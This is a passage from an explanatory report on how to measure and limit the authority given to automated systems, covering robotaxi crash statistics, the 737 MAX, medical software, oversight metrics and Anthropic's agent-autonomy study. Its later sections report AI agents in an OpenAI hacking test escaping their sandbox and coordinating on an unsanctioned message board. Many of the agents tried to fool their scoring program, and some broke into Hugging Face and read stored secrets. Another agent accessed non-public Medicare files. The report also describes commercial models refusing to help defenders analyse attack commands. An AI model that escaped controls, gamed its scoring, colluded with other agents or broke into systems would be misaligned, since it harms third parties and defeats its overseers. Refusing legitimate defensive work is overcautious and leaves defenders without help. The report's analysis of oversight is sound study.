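Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes per mile and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

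The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. To correct for this difference, the researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22 percent met that standard, including the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, in about 50 million miles.

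| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Crashes with injuries (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Crashes with injuries (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

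The 95 percent confidence interval for the first row runs from 60 to 75 percent lower. The two injury rows have matching percentages, but their rates differ by more than a factor of two. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where the human benchmark is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the IIHS study and 6.71 in Waymo's data. Waymo's figure includes an allowance for unreported injury crashes, but the same allowance would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76 percent fewer by the IIHS method. The choice of benchmark can affect the result more than statistical error does.

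Some of the advantage also comes from empty cars, since in 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo to get hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver.

All these figures count crashes regardless of fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) is a journalist's review of reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting someone in circumstances where it might be partly responsible. It struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 mph.

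### How uncertain the fatality rate is

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. That is weak evidence, because human-driven vehicles in the same areas were in only about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time. The human rate is higher than NHTSA's national figure partly because it counts a fatal collision between two cars once for each car.

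If the true rate is *λ* deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles is about e^(−*λN*). This falls to 5 percent when *λN* is about 3, so a company needs roughly 3/*λ* miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below *λ*. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the distance as 275 million miles for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used this kind of reasoning to argue that test driving alone couldn't prove a car safe before its release.

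That distance now takes much less time to drive. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, the safety engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need about 20 years to drive 300 million miles, assuming five miles a ride. In the first half of 2026 it drove about 17 million miles a month, a rate that would cover the distance in a year and a half.

But at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital. If these were the only two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, the rate is 0.7 per 100 million miles,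 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The human rate of 2.2 is inside that range, so Waymo's cars could be over twenty times safer than people on this measure, or slightly more dangerous.

Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Serious crashes give better, though indirect, evidence. Its cars were in about three crashes with serious injury or death, where the human benchmark implies 58, and a fleet that avoided so many serious injuries probably avoided some deaths too. The count is still changing. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, killing him, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

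A fleet's past record is also a poor guide to faults that all its cars share. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo's cars run much the same software, so they can share a fault that leads to this mistake, whereas human drivers make it separately. In April, robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have resulted. The Chinese government publishes no crash data. In the United States, companies must report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

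### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor until 2023. In August 2023, one of its driverless cars collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. A regulator can limit use in this way without knowing the fatality rate.

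On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first seen video of the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that employees had tried to show the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't told the officials what it contained.

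The order left the software's capability unchanged but removed its authority to drive in California without a person in the car. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, which put a person back on the loop. Two days after the order, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV based its decision on one terrible crash and its loss of trust in Cruise, not on a crash rate. That seems reasonable, since a regulator that depends on a company's reports can't estimate a rate once it stops believing them. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that people would probably have reported, but had no comparable mileage to calculate a rate.

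It is also hard to write a rule in advance for what a car should do after a crash. Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had stepped out while it was moving, and then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Cruise's authority shrank after the public had seen its cars at work. Boeing expanded the authority of MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, before the aircraft carried any passengers, and the review didn't keep up with the change.

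The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS corrected this without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds in 2016 after flight tests showed handling problems there.

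| MCAS | Original design | As the airlines flew it |
|---|---|---|
| Where it could act | High-speed manoeuvres | Low-speed flight as well |
| What triggered it | Steep wing angle and high g-force | Steep wing angle alone |
| Largest single movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The aircraft had two sensors for the wing's angle to the air, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If the pilots brought the nose back up with their electric trim switches, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could push the nose down again if the sensor reading was still high. If the pilots undid 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would have moved a net 5 degrees after five rounds. MCAS had a limit on each movement but none on the total, like the refund program with its $50 limit on each payment.

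On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing advised, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to bring the nose up enough by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll of the two crashes to 346.

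Official investigators found that the safety review had lagged behind the design:

- The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they didn't.
- The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would react to MCAS without simulating a failed sensor, which would also set off several other alarms.
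- A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The pilots were formally on the loop, because they could cut power to the stabiliser. But the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening without knowing that MCAS existed.

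According to the House committee, the FAA estimated after the Lion Air crash that without a fix, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Fifteen crashes over several decades average one every two or three years, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

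The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month grounding. Boeing kept MCAS but removed most of the authority that had made it dangerous. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column.

### Insulin pumps that set the dose

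People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, but too much can cause unconsciousness and death within hours. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose. Nobody can approve each adjustment, especially while the patient is asleep.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. It set the background dose by itself, but users still had to enter the carbohydrates in their meals. The FDA initially limited it to people aged 14 and over, and warned that it was unsafe for children under 7 and for anyone who needed less than eight units of insulin a day. If the pump delivered insulin at its maximum automatic rate for four hours, it prompted the user to check their blood sugar.

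The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023 for people aged 6 and over, has more authority. The user enters their body weight once and then describes each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, and the software determines every dose. In a 13-week trial with 326 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, average blood sugar improved with the device and barely changed with standard care. The rate of severe low blood sugar episodes was 17.7 per 100 patient-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with robotaxis, the evidence on the rare, dangerous outcome is weak, though it is good on the common one.

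### Software that diagnoses and prescribes

In 2018 the FDA authorised the software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. This eye disease can cause blindness. In a study of 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87.4 percent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 percent of those without. The FDA limited its use to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with certain other eye conditions or treatments.

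The device's authority depends on the answer it gives. Suppose it examines 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. It sends about 87 of them to an eye specialist, along with about 95 people without the disease, and the specialist can correct those 95 mistakes. It tells the other 13 sick patients to come back in a year. Nobody reviews those results, so it can take 12 months to correct the error. Many of the 1,000 patients might otherwise have had no eye examination, which is a good argument for the device despite the misses.

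Utah has gone further with prescriptions. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The software can't start a patient on a new drug, and doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before it works alone. By the same rule used for the robotaxis, if the doctors find no mistakes in those 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 12 bad renewals per 1,000.

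## Measuring by human time: how long software runs unattended

Utah's prescription trial spares doctors from approving routine renewals. Many robotics researchers and AI companies see saving people's time as the main reason to give software authority. It is easier for a clinic to rent more computers than to find more doctors. On this view, the natural measure of authority is unattended run time, the time between human inputs.

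Measuring unattended time in minutes works equally well for a robot, a taxi and a program that writes code, and nobody has to put a price on a life. The data also arrive quickly. Estimating a robotaxi's fatality rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, but people intervene often enough for a company to count interventions every week. The measure also reflects the limits of human attention, since a person responsible for 50 machines can't watch them all, even if the job requires it.

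### Neglect time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". People mostly want robots that do what they are told and need little attention, so the paper measures how much attention a robot needs.

A robot usually becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. *Neglect time* is how long the user can ignore the robot before its effectiveness falls below the minimum the user will accept. The paper's example is a robot that follows a compass heading until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time to the next obstacle or turning point, so it is shorter in a dense forest than in an open field.

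*Interaction time* is how long the person must attend to the robot before leaving it alone again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort" because most of the work is mental. The person has to understand the robot's situation before touching the controls.

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can run at once:

fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) / interaction time

Suppose robots count stock in a warehouse. Each needs 30 seconds of a supervisor's attention and then works usefully for four and a half minutes. A full cycle takes five minutes, and each robot needs the supervisor for a tenth of it, so the fan-out is 10.

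If engineers double the neglect time to nine minutes, the fan-out rises to 19. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds has the same effect. A better control screen could shorten the interaction that much, but so could a supervisor who glances at the robot's camera feed instead of studying it. In the second case the robots are no better than before, but the supervisor has left more of the decision to them.

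The formula gives an upper limit. With more robots, the supervisor has more to remember, which lengthens each interaction. The robots may also get in each other's way, or two may need help at the same moment. Olsen and Goodrich therefore suggest giving someone more robots than they can handle and counting, at intervals, how many are working effectively. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure the fan-out and the robots' activity time, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. The effort is difficult to time directly because a person looking at a screen may be solving the robot's problem or daydreaming.

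Neglect time is an incomplete measure of authority because it measures how long software can go without a human decision, but not what the software may do in the meantime. A thermostat can run for years without attention, but it can only make a house too hot or too cold. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next place where it needs help. In actual use, neglect time also depends on what the robot fails at and how much the user trusts it, since a nervous user steps in sooner.

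### Miles between takeovers

California collected the best-known field data of this kind. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report each *disengagement*, meaning any switch out of autonomous mode. Dividing the miles driven by the number of disengagements gives the average distance between them. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) reported that Waymo's average rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles. In 2019 Waymo reached 13,219 miles and Cruise 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). It also reported that the companies questioned the value of the data.

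The number of miles per disengagement depends partly on when a company tells its safety drivers to take over. Suppose two companies run identical software for 10,000 miles, and each car makes one mistake that a person must correct. One company tells its drivers to take over only when a crash looks likely, and reports one disengagement. The other tells them to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and reports ten. The first company's figure is 10,000 miles per disengagement and the second's is 1,000, although the second may well be running the safer test. Robohub called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

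A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre will probably have more disengagements even if its software is improving. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of Uber's plan to use Nuro's cars, reports that Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious drivers could explain the drop, and readers can't tell which from the ratio alone. The reports also cover only cars with testing permits, which drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026). A company's commercial driverless service can therefore be much larger than the fleet in its report.

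A more basic problem is that these cars weren't unattended. A safety driver who takes over once in 13,000 miles has still watched the road the whole way, so the car has saved almost none of the driver's attention. In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, miles per disengagement measures how rarely the person had to act, but it is a poor measure of how long the person could have looked away.

California has dropped the requirement. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must instead report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably. The new rules also require data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and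 Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies should find these events harder to redefine than takeovers prompted by a driver's unease, though they still have to judge what counts as a malfunction.

### Taxis per remote assistant

With no safety driver in the car, the remaining human attention comes from remote assistants. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that on 17 February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet was giving over 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, even with no breaks.

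By June the fleet had grown to 3,500 vehicles and was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026). Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer staffing figure, so the February ratio may be out of date.

| | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|
| China's earlier requirement | About 3 |
| Goldman Sachs estimate, 2026 | 6 |
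| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 |

The figures for China's requirement and for Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, come from Human Progress, which adds that Pony.ai was aiming for 30 vehicles per worker by the end of 2025. The Goldman Sachs estimate comes from Wong's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, which also reports the bank's forecast of 26 vehicles per worker by 2035.

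Some of these differences probably come from how workers and vehicles are counted. Waymo counts only the people on duty at one moment. If each works 40 hours a week, keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees, and counting all of them lowers Waymo's ratio from 43 vehicles per worker to about 10. Waymo also counts its whole fleet, including any cars that are parked or charging. The Chinese requirement reflected what regulators would accept, which depended partly on their worries about taxi drivers' jobs, so it shows little about how much help the cars needed.

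Even a consistent ratio would not measure supervision, because Waymo's assistants answer requests that the cars send instead of monitoring the cars continuously. A car can also reject their advice. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, published in the same collection as Aurora (2026), Waymo said its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. So for most of a journey, nobody is in or on the loop. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, said a truck that got no answer would still find a safe way to stop.

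How often the cars get help would be a more informative measure. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure, and all seven refused to give it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. May Mobility argued that without a standard definition, the numbers wouldn't be comparable and could mislead. California had much the same problem with disengagements. A standard definition would solve this, but nobody can write a good one while the companies keep the data secret.

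Publishing the rate could also do harm. Koopman, in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns that counting requests for help works against safety if it pressures companies to minimise them. A car that guesses at a confusing junction keeps the count lower than one that stops and asks. Human help also does not always make a car safer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

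Average ratios are also least useful when many cars need help at once, because a company with enough assistants for an ordinary day can have far too few in a storm. Wong describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when Pony.ai's cars pulled over and an assistant spent several hours checking on them and calling the passengers. If 43 cars need help from one assistant at the same time and each takes a minute, the last one waits 42 minutes.

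### Anthropic's study of its agents

AI companies can measure unattended run time more directly, because their systems log when an agent starts and stops. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs software, and Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its Claude models into their products.

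The researchers measured the length of each Claude Code turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, nearly doubled in about three months.

| Claude Code | From | To | Comparison |
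|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 |
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and with 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Users with around 10 sessions and more experienced ones |
| Human interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August to December 2025 |

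After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, describes a rebound after Anthropic released its next model, Opus 4.6. A trend that depends on one turn in 1,000 can easily change with the mix of users, so three months of growth is weak evidence about the long run.

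By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before each action. Experienced users more often turn these prompts off with full auto-approval, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This report calls that shift moving from in the loop to on the loop.

That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Users who see every prompt can stop an action by refusing it, but once they turn the prompts off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and total human intervention could have fallen. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

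The experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked delegating to the agent may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often people catch harmful acts. A later section discusses an August 2026 experiment on approvals that tested how many harmful acts people catch when they review them.

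Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches, the most common reason, and 11 percent were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Unlike a permission prompt, these pauses also depend on the model's behaviour, so they don't limit what the agent may do when it fails to detect its own uncertainty.

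### What agents do through the API

On the public API, the researchers couldn't link separate requests into sessions, so they examined 998,481 individual tool calls. A tool call is one use of a tool by the agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude itself classified each call:

- 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.
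- 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73 percent figure for calls with human involvement is probably too high. When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. At least a quarter of the calls therefore seem to have had nobody involved. "Involved" is also a looser test than "in the loop".

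Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent for the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore check complex tasks the least, even though mistakes in them are the hardest to spot.

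The 0.8 percent amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of under a million. The two percentages aren't enough to determine how many of those 8,000 involved a person. It could be nearly all of them if people check irreversible actions carefully, or very few if agents mostly send emails unsupervised.

Anthropic acknowledges other limits of the study. It covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Long tasks with many calls count for more than short ones. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications. They also couldn't always tell real actions from tests. For example, one group of calls appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic can't confirm whether any trades took place. The figures may also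 understate human oversight, since customers could review the agent's work later without Anthropic seeing it.

Turn length depends partly on how fast the software works, a problem similar to that of the slow robot. Anthropic offers a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 40-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 16 minutes in that mode, even though the agent would do the same things with the same permissions. Turn length also records only the time without human input, during which the user may be watching every line or may be away.

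### Why METR's time horizon is different

People often confuse turn length with the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, the company's study cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours, compared with about 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile turn. METR has since published longer horizons for newer models.

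The horizon measures a model's capability, not the authority it has been given. METR runs its tests without human interaction or real-world consequences, so the results don't depend on what users let the model do. METR's figures would stay the same even if every company banned AI agents.

The two figures also measure different kinds of time. An agent that finishes a job in 20 minutes that would take a person five hours has shown that it can do five-hour tasks, but it has run for only 20 minutes. Another agent may run all night because it checks a website every ten minutes, a task a person could learn in a moment.

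Anthropic nevertheless argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It has three main pieces of evidence.

Anthropic says that the five-hour and 42-minute figures aren't directly comparable, but that together they suggest practice lags behind capability. The gap is weak evidence of that, because if Claude works seven times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person five hours in about 43 minutes. The short median turn doesn't show a lag either, since many users may have small requests.

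Another piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumping each time Anthropic released a better model. This is better evidence because it suggests that users' habits and the product's design also limit how long agents run. But growth would also be smooth if users took weeks to discover what a new model can do, so smoothness alone can't show how much capability remains unused.

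The third comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions per session fell. This shows that people could delegate more and still get better results. The same pattern would also appear if capability and authority rose together, with no gap between them.

A company could test the claim by randomly giving some users longer limits or fewer prompts, then comparing the finished work and the number of harmful mistakes. If the agents with more freedom did as well, there would be an overhang on those tasks. There probably is one for many users, since the default setting requires approval of every action and some people never change defaults. But a user may be right not to leave a model alone for five hours if it fails half the time on tasks of that length.

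### How much review an agent needs

All of these measures describe how much attention people give. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much they *should* give, based on how reliable the agent is. The full theory is elaborate, but one result needs only simple algebra.

Let *s* be the share of outputs that the agent gets right by itself, *c* the share of errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *q* the share of outputs that people review. The share that ends up correct is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*cq*. To reach a target *p*, people must review at least this share:

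*q* = (*p* − *s*) / ((1 − *s*)*c*)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55 percent of the time, reviewers catch 65 percent of its errors, and the target accuracy is 80 percent. People must then review about 85 percent of its work. If the agent were right 75 percent of the time, reviewing 31 percent would be enough. If it stayed at 55 percent and reviewers caught only half of its errors, the formula would give 111 percent, so even reviewing all of its work would not reach the target.

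The result can be converted into human time. If the agent produces 100 outputs an hour and each review takes two minutes, reviewing 85 of them takes nearly three hours, so one agent would keep about three people busy. Reviewing 31 percent would take 62 minutes, so one person could almost keep up.

Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulated data, and the formula makes strong assumptions. It treats every error as equally bad, so a wrong comma counts as much as a deleted database. It also assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors no matter how many outputs they read. Tired reviewers probably catch fewer, so reviewing more of the work could help less than the formula predicts.

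The paper also describes a problem it calls masking, in which good reviewers hide an agent's decline. Suppose people review everything and catch 65 percent of the errors, while the agent's own success rate falls from 75 to 55 percent. The success rate after review falls only from 91 to 84 percent, still above the target of 80. A manager who saw only the corrected work might cut back on reviews, even though the minimum share of work that people must review to meet the target had risen from 31 to 85 percent.

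## Measuring by human time: how long a fault runs before someone stops it

The time to stop measures how long a fault runs before someone stops it. Unattended run time doesn't capture this delay, since it only shows how rarely people step in. An agent that asks its user something every 45 seconds can still have a fault that nobody catches for months.

This measure also covers acts that nobody authorised, because in practice a system can do anything it is capable of until someone stops it. The AI agents discussed below had no permission to break into anyone's computers, so an inspector who read their permissions would have found that their delegated authority was small.

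### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and halting

To stop a fault, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out the cause, decide to stop it, and then do so. When the refund program in the first section pays 600 claims an hour, the alarm alerts the manager. The manager still has to find out whether the program is faulty or everyone is returning a faulty product, decide whether to risk annoying honest customers, and shut the program down.

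A kill switch shortens only the last part, the shutdown itself. If a fault goes unnoticed for 54 days and the shutdown then takes an hour, an instant switch reduces the total by less than 0.1 percent. Monitoring helps people notice a fault sooner, and good logs help them diagnose it faster. A firm can speed up the decision by agreeing in advance who may order a stop and on what evidence. A preset limit makes noticing, diagnosis and decision unnecessary, but only for faults that increase the quantity it limits.

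People can also halt a system before they diagnose it, which Knight Capital's staff didn't do. Stopping first makes sense when a pause does little harm, as is usually the case with refunds or a test of an AI model. It is harder to recommend for an insulin pump or an aircraft's flight controls, where a halt can be as dangerous as the fault.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Agents running on these models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

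Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI never meant them to have, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the outside internet at 00:06 on 8 July (all times in this case are UTC). They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. About 281 hours passed between the first internet access and the first stopped run, 98 percent of them before the alert.

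The alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were also attacking. OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when it reported some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

After the alert, staff took five and a half hours to diagnose the problem and decide what to do. In that time the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved the challenge it had originally been given.

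The 98 percent depends on when the fault began. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. If the fault began in May or June, OpenAI noticed it fairly quickly, and most of the delay came from deciding whether to stop it. The staff's advice may have seemed reasonable, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

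OpenAI halted part of the system before the break-in. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed a server, staff found signs of a serious compromise, took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Halting first is a good rule only if the system stays halted until the diagnosis is finished.

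Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its plan includes a list of behaviours that staff must escalate and clearer rules on who may pause or end a run.

OpenAI supplied the times for its own side. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts, but their investigation did not cover the company's response. In a letter citing the New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) complains that OpenAI gave the investigators data on only one week. The investigators describe the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly every transcript they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

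Hugging Face was much quicker, though it also had trouble noticing the attack. Several of its security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the company didn't raise their priority as it should have, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 were on Saturday 11 July, or about five a minute. The last came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut network access. Many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July for reasons Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine, so the defenders' response may not be the only reason the attack ended.

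Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI models let the company analyse the attack in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, which refused to process the attackers' commands because their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran a model on its own computers. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, including at weekends.

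### Breaches that went unnoticed for weeks

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament.

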